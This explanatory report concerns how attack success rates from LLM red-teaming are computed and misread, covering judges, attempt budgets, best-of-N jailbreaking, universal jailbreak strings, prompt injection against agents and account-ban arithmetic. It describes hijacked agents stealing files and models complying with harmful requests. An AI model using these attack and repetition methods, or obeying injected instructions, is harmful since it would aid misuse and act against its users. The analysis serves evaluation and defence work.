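# What an attack success rate of 0% or 100% does and does not tell safety decision makers

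## What is being counted when a red team reports 0% or 100%?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find out how it fails. AI developers, government institutes and independent testers red-team language models mostly to test their safeguards, which are the refusal training, filters, monitoring and account measures meant to prevent misuse. Testers usually summarize the outcome as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful goals for which someone judged that an attack succeeded. An ASR of 0% or 100% does not necessarily mean that the safeguards passed or failed.

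Kimi K3.1 Pro had attack success rates close to both 0% and 100% in one published test. The Beijing company Moonshot AI introduced the model in October 2026 as its most capable open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It announced limits on the model's hacking ability at the same time, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). About two weeks later, the research organisation FAR.AI published its test of the safeguards, *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026). The model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. When the testers added the same short piece of text to each request, it complied with up to 99.4%, and the text worked in every threat domain they tested.

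The added text was a universal jailbreak. A jailbreak is an input or series of inputs that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent, and a universal one works across most or all requests in a harmful domain. Universality matters because people can use such a method without having the skill to find it. FAR.AI made this point about DeepSeek-V4-Pro, another open-weight model, in *Security Stress Test*. People with little skill can reuse a single fixed string across many queries, and the developer cannot patch the copies they have already downloaded. FAR.AI now ranks models by what a reliable jailbreak would cost an attacker, as it explains in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

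Testers also use this statistic for prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act against its user. The user is therefore the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which Yoshua Bengio chairs and which aims to inform policymakers, cites falling success rates for prompt injection as evidence that models have become better at resisting attacks.

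### Goals and attempts

The arithmetic is simple. A tester writes a list of *n* harmful requests, collects the model's response to each, and passes every pair to a judge. The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether the attack succeeded. It returns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and the ASR is the average:

$$ASR = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(R_i; P_i)$$

Here *P* is a request, *R* is the response to it and *J* is the judge's verdict. A rate is saturated when it is at or very near 0% or 100%, which means the judge gave the same verdict nearly every time.

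Two papers on safety across languages use almost the same formula but count different things with it. *ACTR* (2026) scores a response 1 if it fulfils the malicious intent of the request, with a language model judging whether it meaningfully complies. *Minionese* (2026) scores a response 1 if the WildGuard classifier does not label it a refusal. Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful requests with 60 refusals, 15 rambling non-answers and 25 usable answers. The ASR would be 25% under the *ACTR* rule and 40% under the *Minionese* rule.

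If we generously assume that the judge never errs, this difference makes 0% a stronger result under the *Minionese* rule and 100% a stronger result under the *ACTR* rule. A model that scores 0% under the *Minionese* rule refused every request, so it cannot have fulfilled any, but a model that scores 0% under the *ACTR* rule may have complied every time and produced useless answers. A score of 100% under the *ACTR* rule means that every answer served the attacker's purpose, whereas a model could reach 100% under the *Minionese* rule by rambling alone.

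*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the word "attack" in "attack success rate" is misleading. Most published rates give the fraction of *goals* that the attacker achieved, not the fraction of attacks that worked. The two are the same when the attacker makes one try per goal, but they can differ when there are more, because the tester has to choose a rule for combining the tries at each goal.

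A hypothetical case shows how much the reported success rate depends on the counting rule. A tester tries ten fixed attacks on each of ten harmful goals. Each attack works on exactly one goal, a different one for each attack, so ten of the hundred combinations succeed.

| What the tester counts | ASR |
|---|---|
| Attempts that worked, out of all attempts | 10% |
| Goals on which the single best attack worked | 10% |
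| Goals on which at least one attack worked | 100% |
| Goals on which every attack worked | 0% |

All four figures correctly describe the same hundred results, and the rules behind them are not unusual. Chouldechova and colleagues found well-known papers using the name "Top-1" for both "at least one attack" and "the single best attack". They also found that authors often define their ASR ambiguously and leave its computation out of the code they publish. Under the "at least one" rule, extra tries alone can raise a rate from near zero to near 100%. Stricter rules lower rates. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) required ten harmful verdicts out of ten where a single verdict had been enough, and rates fell by 12 to 24 percentage points.

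### What a rate is an estimate of

Chouldechova and colleagues at Microsoft ask when it is valid to compare two such rates, and they start from a clinical trial. If 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one, then saying that more of them survived on the new treatment is a *descriptive* claim about those patients. Saying that a new jailbreak succeeded on 65% of goals and an old one on 40% is the same kind of claim about those attacks. A doctor who prescribes the new treatment to the next patient relies on an *inferential* claim, that survival would also be higher in the wider population the trial was supposed to represent. Calling the treatment better is an *evaluative* claim, which goes a step further because side effects, cost and access may matter as well as three-year survival.

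An ASR of 0% can lead to the same three kinds of claim. "None of these 200 requests got a harmful answer from this version of the model" is descriptive. "Requests like these will rarely get a harmful answer" is inferential, and it depends on what "like these" covers. "The model is safe" is evaluative, and it can be false even if the inference is sound. A model that refused every request, including harmless ones, would score 0%, but few people would want it. Chouldechova and colleagues note that most jailbreak studies equate safety with refusal, and that researchers increasingly question this.

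To make the inferential step precise, they treat the observed ASR as an estimate of an underlying quantity, the attack success probability, which they write as α. With one try per goal it is

$$\alpha = \mathbb{P}_{P \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,s(L(P); P) = 1\,]$$

α is the probability that the system *L*, given a harmful request *P* drawn at random from a distribution of goals 𝒟, produces a response that meets the success criterion *s*. What α measures depends on the success criterion, the distribution of goals, the conditions of the attack, and the rule for combining attempts. If two studies differ in any of these, their rates estimate different things, and a larger sample won't make them comparable.

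The success criterion is the standard a perfectly informed expert would apply. The judge in the ASR formula only stands in for that expert, sometimes badly. A criterion has to be sensible as well as precise. The paper's example of a precise but worthless criterion is a rule that counts any response containing the word "hibiscus" as a success.

The list of test requests is likewise only a stand-in for the distribution of goals. Chouldechova's team at Microsoft re-examined a large study by Chu and co-authors, who had written 160 supposedly harmful requests, ten for each of 16 categories from companies' usage policies. Depending on the model, 31% to 52% of these requests succeeded on a single try with no jailbreak, and in some categories 80% to 94% did. But some of the supposedly harmful requests were for things like tips on using adult dating apps. Chu and co-authors had reported an ASR above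 80% on two OpenAI models for requests about political activities. Chouldechova's team found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A high ASR on this list is therefore poor evidence of weak safeguards.

A bad list of test requests can also make a model look safer than it is. If a developer's training data happen to include the test requests, the ASR may drop to 0% on those requests without changing on any others.

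Security specialists describe the conditions of an attack in a threat model, which states who attacks and with what goals, access, skill and resources. The US standards institute NIST (2025) similarly sorts attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Chouldechova and colleagues define a threat model a little more broadly, to include the success criterion and the distribution of goals as well. The conditions include details that a headline figure tends to leave out, such as whether the attackers developed their method on the target system or a different one, and whether the testers scored it on the same requests they had used to tune it or on new ones. A method tuned and scored on one list of requests may do worse on another.

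Comparing attack success rates that combine attempts under different rules is, according to the paper, like comparing two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on another. No medical journal would accept that, but the paper reports equivalent comparisons in widely cited jailbreak papers.

The two Kimi figures are compatible because they estimate the probability of success under different conditions. The 0.3% figure applies when the attacker only asks, and the 99.4% figure applies when the attacker has the text. The 0.3% figure is relevant to idle or impulsive misuse, but close to irrelevant for anyone who means to do harm and can copy a few lines. The 99.4% is reported as an "up to" figure, so it is the top of a range and not an average.

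The falling rates for prompt injection support a claim of progress if the testers kept the goals, conditions and combining rule comparable from year to year, and if the judge stayed about as accurate. Reusing the same test each year does not guarantee that the rates are comparable, since a newer model may have been trained on it.

The medical comparison is imperfect. A trial's patients can be a fair sample of a population that exists whether or not anyone runs the trial, but attackers choose their goals and methods, and they look for cases where the safeguards fail. The tester therefore often has to assume a distribution 𝒟 that real attackers need not follow. Stating 𝒟 is still useful, because readers can then ask whether real attackers would behave as the tester assumed.

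### Existence and frequency

Some red teams look for examples of bad behaviour, including kinds nobody had thought of, without trying to measure how often it occurs. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming, as an "existence proof", from their criticism. They cite Anthropic, which has described red teaming as a qualitative approach that can come before automated, quantitative tests.

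The question in such work is whether *any* attack within the threat model succeeds. One successful attack is enough to show that the answer is yes. To show that the answer is no, a team would have to rule out every wording, language, conversation length and method, including methods nobody has invented yet. If a team makes 10,000 attempts that all fail and an outsider then succeeds on the first try, the team may not have made any mistake. Its results were accurate for the attempts it made, which didn't include the successful attack.

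Failures still provide some evidence. If the tester drew the attempts at random from a stated distribution, a long run of failures puts an upper bound on α for that distribution. This bound is an estimate of frequency and does not extend to other kinds of attack. It cannot prove that no successful attack exists, however many failures the tester adds.

A single successful attack, by contrast, can show that a model's safeguards can fail, but not how often. If a tester publishes one conversation in which a model gives dangerous help, an expert can check whether the help is really dangerous by reading the response. But the tester may have needed two tries or two million, and readers can't calculate a success rate without that number.

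A team that only wants to know whether the safeguards can fail has its answer at the first genuine success, and the rest of a 100% score adds nothing on that point. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, even the 0.3% was enough to show that plain requests sometimes get through, provided that at least one of those answers really was harmful. One success can't establish that a *universal* jailbreak exists, because calling a method universal is a claim about how often it works. Struppek and colleagues needed a high success rate from one unchanged text across many requests and several domains.

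## How can more attempts turn a 1% rate into 100%?

Most language models choose each word partly at random, so an attacker whose request is refused once may get an answer by repeating it. The attempt budget, K, is the number of tries the attacker gets at each goal. The one-shot rate is the ASR when each goal gets a single try. The best-of-K rate is the ASR under the "at least one" rule when each goal gets K tries.

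For a single goal, the best-of-K rate follows from *p*, the chance that one try succeeds. One try fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the tries are independent, all K of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^K, so the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

With *p* = 1% and K = 392, the chance that every try fails is 0.99^392, or about 2%. The attacker therefore succeeds with probability 98%. (The odd number 392 comes from a published experiment described below.)

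| Chance per try | K = 10 | K = 100 | K = 392 | K = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 32% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

While K × *p* is small, the best-of-K rate is roughly K × *p*, so ten tries are about ten times as likely to succeed as one. Beyond that, each extra try adds less. At 1% per try, an attacker needs 69 tries for an even chance of success and 299 for a 95% chance. A test can produce a result of exactly 100%, even though the formula never does. If a tester made 1,000 tries at each of 100 goals, all with *p* = 1%, there would be a more than 99% chance that every goal was reached at least once, giving a result of 100%.

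The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that *p* stays the same from one try to the next, but either assumption may not be true. If a system always gives the same response to the same input, a request that fails once will fail every time. An attacker who learns from failures and redesigns the attack can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises between tries.

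Errors by the judge accumulate in the same way. If a judge wrongly labels 1% of harmless responses as harmful, and its errors are independent, the attacker will appear to succeed on 98% of goals after 392 tries at each, even if the model never gave any real help. A high best-of-K rate is therefore credible only if the judge's false alarm rate is very low, much lower than a one-shot rate would require.

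### Easy goals and hard goals

Putting a published one-shot rate into the formula as *p* doesn't give the success rate a persistent attacker would achieve, because the published rate is an average over goals and the formula applies to one goal at a time.

Suppose a tester has ten goals, and each try at a goal succeeds with probability *p* = 10%. The one-shot rate is 10% on average. After 50 tries at each goal, the attacker has a 99.5% chance of having achieved any given one and will usually have achieved all ten. If instead one goal has *p* = 100% and the other nine have *p* = 0, the one-shot rate is again 10%, but it stays at 10% however many tries the attacker makes. If five goals have *p* = 20% and five have *p* = 0, the one-shot rate is also 10%, and the rate after 50 tries is 50%.

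These examples are the two extremes. If the average chance of success per try is *p̄*, the best-of-K rate must lie between *p̄* and 1 − (1 − *p̄*)^K. It equals the upper limit when all goals are equally hard, and the lower limit when every goal is either certain or impossible. Variation in difficulty between goals always puts the rate below the upper limit, because extra tries are wasted on goals the attacker would have achieved anyway.

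If we treat Kimi K3.1 Pro's 0.3% on direct requests as a one-shot rate, the rate after 392 tries could be anywhere from 0.3% to 69%. Narrowing that range requires separate results for each goal, with enough tries at each to tell a goal with *p* = 1% from one with *p* = 0.

### The method that got 392 tries

Chouldechova and colleagues critique a comparison of two attacks in which the number of attempts probably explains much of the difference in ASR. Huang and co-authors tested both attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. They reported an ASR of 89% for their own method, which varies the settings that control how the model picks its words, and 31% for an established method, which uses an algorithm to refine the wording of an attack. They concluded that theirs was more effective.

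The two methods got different numbers of chances to succeed. For each harmful request, Huang and co-authors ran their own method under 49 settings and collected eight responses under each, 392 in total. A scoring model picked the most promising response, and a judge decided whether it was a success. The established method went through 500 rounds of refinement for each request, but the testers collected and judged only one response at the end. The 89% for Huang and co-authors' method is therefore close to a best-of-392 rate, while the 31% for the established method is based on one response per request.

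For any request with at least a 1% chance of success per try, 392 tries give at least a 98% chance of success. So a method with a very low success rate per try could have scored 89%, as long as few of the requests were close to impossible. We therefore can't tell from the two figures which method is better. Chouldechova's team suggests a fairer test, which would count the established method as successful if any of 392 of its 500 intermediate versions worked.

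The team also reran the experiment on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat with the same 100 requests, this time collecting 49 responses to each request under every setting. The one-shot rate stayed at about 20% under all but the most random settings, while the best-of-49 rate climbed as the settings became more random. More randomness made many of the easier requests less likely to succeed, but it raised others from practically zero to a small chance. These changes roughly cancelled out in the one-shot average. The best-of-49 rate still rose because a small chance of success on each try adds up quickly over 49 tries.

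Ranking settings or models by their one-shot rates can therefore mislead, because two systems can be equally safe when a person asks once but differ greatly when that person asks 49 times.

In another test, Chouldechova and colleagues used no jailbreak. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat each of Chu and co-authors' 160 requests 50 times, unmodified, at a high randomness setting. At least one response was judged a success for 83% of the requests. Chu and co-authors had reported 88% for the best of the 17 jailbreak methods they tried on this model, with about 50 tries per request, and less than 60% for many of the others. The two rates are not strictly comparable because the judges differed. Still, a new jailbreak that succeeds on 60% of requests in 50 tries has not been shown to beat plain repetition. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the rate for repetition alone alongside any best-of-K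 rate for a new method.

Many of these requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% is a poor measure of danger, but it is good evidence that the chance of success varies between requests. Chu and co-authors found a one-shot rate of 31% for this model. If every request had a 31% chance per try, 50 tries would have achieved all of them. Instead, 17% still failed, though part of the gap may come from the two studies using different settings and judges.

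### Why success grows as a power law

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes et al., 2024) had already introduced an attack based on repetition. The attacker makes small random changes to a request and sends new versions until one gets through. N is the number of tries, which this report calls K. The attack requires no knowledge of the model's inner workings, only the time and money for up to 10,000 tries per request.

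The most interesting result was the shape of the curve. Hughes and co-authors found that the ASR followed a regular pattern across many models, and for images and audio as well as text:

$$-\log(\mathrm{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. When the ASR is close to 100%, the left-hand side nearly equals the share of goals not yet achieved, so that share shrinks as a power of N. If *b* is 0.5, an attacker needs 100 times as many tries to cut the share to a tenth. The pattern was so regular that the researchers could forecast the success of a large attack from a tenth as many samples.

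This is puzzling at first. Under the best-of-K formula, the chance that a goal is still unachieved after K tries is (1 − *p*)^K, which shrinks exponentially, far faster than a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer et al., 2025) explains how both can be true. Each goal does follow an exponential curve, but at its own rate. The easy goals are achieved early and the remaining ones are increasingly hard, so average progress keeps slowing down.

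A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the one-shot chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The average share of goals still unachieved after K tries is then

$$\int_0^1 (1-p)^K\,dp = \frac{1}{K+1}$$

After 50 tries, about 2% of the goals remain unachieved. If every goal had the average chance of 50%, fewer than one in a trillion would remain. More generally, if the density of goals near *p* = 0 is proportional to *p*^(*b*−1), the share unachieved after K tries shrinks like K^(−*b*). A low *b* means that many goals are very hard but not impossible, so the attacker's progress is slow but doesn't stop. If some goals are impossible, the success rate levels off below 100%.

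The power law does not fit the data perfectly. For some models, including GPT-4o, Hughes and co-authors saw signs that success grew slightly faster than the power law predicts. They also thought that a judge with fewer false alarms would give more accurate results at large N. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the tries were not quite independent samples, because the testers sent them in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success. This makes it harder to estimate each goal's chance of success per try, and two ways of estimating *b* agreed less well on these data than on a set of problems that each got 10,000 independent tries.

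*Escaping Alignment* (2026) goes further and disputes that the growth follows a clean power law. Other researchers had reported that it turns exponential when N is large enough. According to *Escaping Alignment*, this turn may come from the limited size of the test lists rather than any change in how the attack works. That seems plausible, because any finite list has a hardest achievable goal, and once only that goal is left, the curve has to follow that goal's exponential. The dispute mainly affects how far a decision maker can trust a forecast. A curve fitted to 100 tries may be a fair guide to 1,000, but it is a weak basis for claims about a million tries or about goals that weren't on the list.

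### Agents under repeated attack

The same arithmetic applies to prompt injection. A January 2025 *Technical Blog* from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests on an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for a user with tools such as email and file storage. The agent ran on an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI staff tested it with AgentDojo, a public framework in which an agent encounters a prompt injection while working on a legitimate task. If the agent carries out the injected task, the attacker has hijacked it.

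CAISI looked closely at five malicious tasks. The mildest was sending a harmless email to an untrusted recipient. The most elaborate involved stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending a ransom demand. The average success rate was 57% with one try at each attack and 80% with 25 tries.

If every attack had a 57% chance of success, all of them would have succeeded within 25 tries. The success rate rose by only 23 points, so some attacks must have had very low chances or none. CAISI found large differences between tasks, with a low success rate for data theft. CAISI warns against dismissing such a task, because it would do much more damage than a harmless email. Another reason not to dismiss it is that a task that succeeds 2% of the time can become a serious threat if attackers can repeat it cheaply, while one that already succeeds 90% of the time has little room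 to rise.

Public competitions test agents with far more attempts, and with people who adapt their approach. In 2025 a month-long competition drew more than 1.8 million adversarial prompts against agents in simulated workplaces with tools, memory and company policies. The organisers used the results to build a benchmark of prompt injections that reached an ASR of 100% against leading agents. Because these attacks came out of such a large search, the 100% figure is not the chance that a new attacker's first idea will work.

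In a later competition hosted by the security company Gray Swan, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. CAISI analysed the results with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. An attack counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates for individual models ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%, but at least one attack succeeded against every model.

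### What current reports give

When new models come out, Gray Swan now publishes results for them on its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The headline figure for chemical and biological misuse is the chance of a "break", or successful jailbreak, in one attempt. In November 2026, the figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were 1.4% for chemical misuse and 2.9% for biological misuse. For Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, they were 5.7% and 6.2%.

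These are one-shot rates, so the limits given earlier apply. After 50 independent tries, Astra's chemical rate could be anywhere from 1.4% to 51%, and Neon's from 5.7% to 95%. The true values are probably well inside those ranges, but the ranges overlap so much that we can't be sure from the one-shot rates that Astra would still have the lower rate against a persistent attacker.

The tracker also covers Gray Swan's public competitions, where it counts each message from a participant as an attempt. One tally lists 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people, and 2.8% of the attempts produced a break. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter, produced one. Although many of the others may have given up after a few messages, the chance per try clearly depends on who is trying as well as on the model and the goal. The 2.8% is an average over all attempts and need not match any one participant's *p*.

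A few developers report results for several values of K on the same test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives results on a Gray Swan benchmark of 1,804 prompt injections across 37 scenarios. The attacker's chance of success against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% with one attempt, 0.7% with ten and 1.0% with fifteen. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. At such low rates, success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts, as expected from the formula. For most models from other developers, the attacker's chance of success was between 24% and 53% with fifteen attempts.

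The same document has results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, which refines its attacks over time. Shade got 200 attempts at each scenario, and Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios in which at least one did. The last column below is this report's own calculation, which applies the best-of-K formula as if all scenarios had been equally hard.

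| System and test | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | Expected if equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, coding, stronger Shade, extra safeguard on | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older Shade | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 40 |
| Sonnet 5, coding, older Shade | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 18 |
| Opus 5, computer use | 0.18% | 1 of 14 | 4 |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 |

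In the top row, ASRs of 18% and 100% describe the same 8,000 attempts. In the computer-use rows, five attempts succeeded against Opus 5, all in one scenario, while two succeeded against Fable 5.1, each in a different scenario. Opus 5 therefore looks worse if we count successful attempts but better if we count scenarios with a success. Anthropic says that a difference this small could be noise.

The figures for Fable 5.1 reflect the whole product more than the model itself. When a filter flags a request as possibly related to hacking, the product sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the older version of Shade, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that got a valid response. Fable 5.1 itself answered 369 requests, and none of the attacks on those succeeded.

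Budgets also differ within this document. Anthropic's browser tests allowed ten tries per scenario instead of 200, and used attacks that its testers had developed against an earlier model. With the strongest safeguards on, none of these attacks worked against Fable 5.1 in any of 110 scenarios. Because the tests differed in these ways, comparing that 0% with the 40 out of 40 for coding doesn't show that browsing is safer.

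Not all developers report results by number of attempts. VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.2, gave prompt injection scores without showing how they changed over repeated attempts.

### Who gets hundreds of tries?

Anthropic calls the Shade tests deliberately permissive. It argues that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they are attacking, and that every further attempt raises the chance that someone will notice. How much these obstacles reduce the risk depends on the kind of attacker.

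People who try to jailbreak a model through a company's website or programming interface are the most exposed. The company can see their failed attempts, slow them down and close their accounts. A limit on speed alone does little. At 50 messages a day, 392 tries take eight days. Bans can do much more. Suppose each try succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure leads to a ban with probability *d*. The chance of succeeding before the ban is

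$$\frac{p}{p+d-pd}$$

Take a hypothetical case where each attempt has a 1% chance of success (*p*) and each failure has a 10% chance of getting the account banned (*d*). An attacker with one account then has about a 9% chance of ever succeeding, compared with 98% for an attacker who can make 392 attempts without being banned. Monitoring can therefore matter even when the model itself is no harder to break. But an attacker with ten accounts would have a 62% chance, so the protection depends on how well the company can stop people from coming back under a new name, and therefore on how much it costs them to do so.

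None of this applies to someone who has downloaded an open-weight model. The developer can't see the attempts or ban anyone for making them, and the only limit is the price of running the model. For such a model, a one-shot success rate just above zero is little reassurance unless the tester also shows that attacks on the remaining goals still fail after many tries.

In prompt injection, the number of attempts depends on whether the attacker needs a particular victim. An attacker who wants to hijack one person's agent may get only a few tries before the victim or the provider becomes suspicious, and may not even find out whether they worked. An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is can send the same email to a thousand people. If each agent that reads it has an independent 0.1% chance of obeying, the attacker has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. Each user faces a single attempt,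 so the one-shot rate is the right number for them, but a company that runs all thousand agents faces the 63% chance.

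## Does a judged success mean that the attacker got something harmful?

An attack success rate depends on a judge's verdicts, and changing the judge can move it from one end of the scale to the other. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests each time, and had three automated judges assess the answers. The table shows results for two of these jailbreaks, averaged over the three models, and for a separate test in which the researchers sent each request to Llama 2 7B 100 times with no jailbreak.

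| What the testers did | Word matching | Trained classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated the request into a less common language | 96% | 63% | 3% |
| Placed the request in a fictional story | 66% | 0% | 37% |
| Repeated the plain request 100 times | 100% | 80% | 50% |

Translation attacks on these models are judged to succeed nearly always or hardly ever, depending on the judge. The researchers read Vicuna's 50 final translation answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English, which is not a refusal but gives the attacker nothing.

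The language model's figures may be wrong, since Nguyen and colleagues did not check that judge against independent labels. One of them read through the answers to the repeated requests and, using informal criteria, estimated the true rate at about 42%.

### How judges decide

A word-matching judge searches the answer for stock phrases of refusal and records a success if it finds none. This takes almost no computing power and always gives the same result for the same answer, but a success shows only that those phrases are absent. A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to sort answers into successes and failures. Some researchers have instead used filters built to detect toxic language, which can miss a dangerous answer written calmly and can flag an abusive one that is useless to the attacker. A third option is to give a general-purpose language model the request, the answer and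 instructions for judging, and ask it for a verdict or a score.

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, compared several judges with human labels on 1,361 answers, using a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken). Word matching overstated the score by 0.48 on average, and OpenAI's moderation filter understated it by 0.16. Their own judge, StrongREJECT, was within about 0.01. It uses a language model to decide whether the answer is a refusal and to rate how specific and how convincing it is:

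$$\text{score} = (1-\text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

A refusal and a compliant answer with no content both score 0. When Nguyen and colleagues gave the same scoring instructions to a different language model, the score for translation fell to 3%.

Judges have improved since then, but they still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six common judges on two sets of human-labelled answers. The best was JADES, which breaks the request into sub-questions and scores how well the answer deals with each. It agreed with the human labels on 92% of one set and 95% of the other. The developers of JADES built one of those sets, but JADES also did best on the other.

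The other set held 330 answers, none of them refusals, and human labelers marked only 73 as successes. Word matching would presumably have counted nearly all 330 as successes. The JailbreakBench judge, which gives a single overall verdict, classified 86% of these answers correctly, but 35% of the answers it labeled successes were failures.

Human judgement is the usual reference, but it often comes from hired labellers, not specialists. Labellers can recognise a refusal, but it takes a chemist to judge whether a chemical procedure would work, and few studies can afford to have one read thousands of answers.

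Developers can also write their own definition of harm into a judge's instructions, but the judge may not follow it. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 model judges and found them broadly unlikely to change a verdict when the context or the definition of safety departed from their built-in view.

### What judge errors do to a rate

Suppose a tester makes one try per goal. As before, α is the true probability that an answer meets the success criterion. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it flags an answer that meets the criterion, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags one that doesn't. A flagged answer is either a real success that the judge caught, which happens with probability TPR × α, or a failure that it wrongly passed, which happens with probability FPR × (1 − α). The expected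 measured rate, written 𝔼(ASR), is the sum:

$$\mathbb{E}(ASR) = \mathrm{TPR}\times\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally safe systems can look different. Both systems have a true success rate α of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. On system A, the judge recognizes 76% of the successes and mistakes 16% of the failures for successes, so the measured rate is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%. On system B, it recognizes 90% of the successes and mistakes 30% of the failures for successes, which gives 60%. System B appears 14 points worse only because the judge makes different mistakes on its answers.

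Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook Claude 2.1's distinctive but harmless way of responding for compliance, a mistake they rarely made with other models. They recommend that testers report a judge's error rates separately for each system and each attack.

A tester who knows those error rates can work backwards to the true rate by rearranging the formula:

$$\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}(ASR)-\mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}}$$

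This gives 50% for both systems in the example. It fails if TPR and FPR are equal, because the judge then flags successes and failures at the same rate, so its verdicts provide no information about whether an attack succeeded.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four model judges with 6,642 human labels and reports that, on average, they did only slightly better than chance. The judges were sometimes wrong even when they agreed almost unanimously, so a panel of them is not a reliable fix. However, the researchers only labelled answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded most plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the result applies to disputed answers rather than a whole test, and it gives more reason to doubt high attack success rates than low ones.

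An attack success rate of 0% or 100% is easier to audit than one in between, because the judge can have made only one kind of error. Any errors behind a 0% are successes the judge missed, and any errors behind a 100% are failures it counted as successes. A sceptic should therefore read a sample of the responses and look for that kind of error.

### False alarms over many tries

A judge's false alarms add up over repeated tries. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, the chance that it labels 200 of them correctly is 0.98^200, or 1.8%. A tester who makes 200 tries at each goal will therefore report about 98% success, even if the model never produced anything harmful.

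To keep false successes below 5% of goals in this test, the judge could wrongly count no more than about one in 3,900 harmless answers as a success. Mu measured false positive rates of 3.9% and 5.8% for JADES, the best of the six judges. At 3.9%, 18 tries would give a better than even chance of a false success on any one goal.

That comparison is a little unfair to JADES because the 3.9% comes from the set without refusals, and a judge should make fewer mistakes when most answers are plain refusals. Its errors may also cluster on a few confusing goals, which would leave fewer goals affected. Still, a judge with 95% accuracy isn't necessarily good enough for a best-of-200 rate.

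*A Coin Flip for Safety* gives evidence that this affects published comparisons. In one comparison, Best-of-N, the repeated-sampling attack, had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged answers that were actually harmful. They advise testers to collect several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

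Human checking also takes less work than it sounds. With 100 goals and 200 tries at each, the judge in the example would flag about 400 of the 20,000 answers. A person could read those 400 and find that all were harmless.

### How a judge can produce a false 0%

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) reports an ASR of 0% that resulted from the choice of judge. Eight language models labelled the same 900 answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. Llama 3.1 8B, a judge small enough to run on a single graphics card, labelled none of the answers as compliance, which gives an ASR of 0%. Claude Opus 5 labelled 19.9% of them as compliance. Human labels on a sample of 89 answers implied a rate of 28.2% for the full set, though with a wide margin of error because the sample was so small.

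The small judge, Llama, seems to have labelled answers by their style rather than their content. Its instructions described an evasion as an answer that retreats into fiction, role-play or a general overview without giving harmful detail. Several of the jailbreaks worked by getting the model to give harmful detail in those forms. Of the 128 answers that the study's reference judge labelled as compliance, Llama labelled 96 as evasions and 32 as refusals.

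A routine check of the judge might not have caught this, because Llama agreed with the reference judge on 78% of the answers. A judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have agreed on about 72%, since that is the share the reference judge labelled as refusals. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many answers fell into each category. A count of about 180 evasions and no compliance would prompt someone to read the evasions.

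More tries make up for a judge's misses only if those misses are random. If a judge has an independent 50% chance of catching each real success, it has less than a 0.1% chance of missing ten in a row. But if it never flags harmful instructions inside a story, it will miss them however many tries the tester makes.

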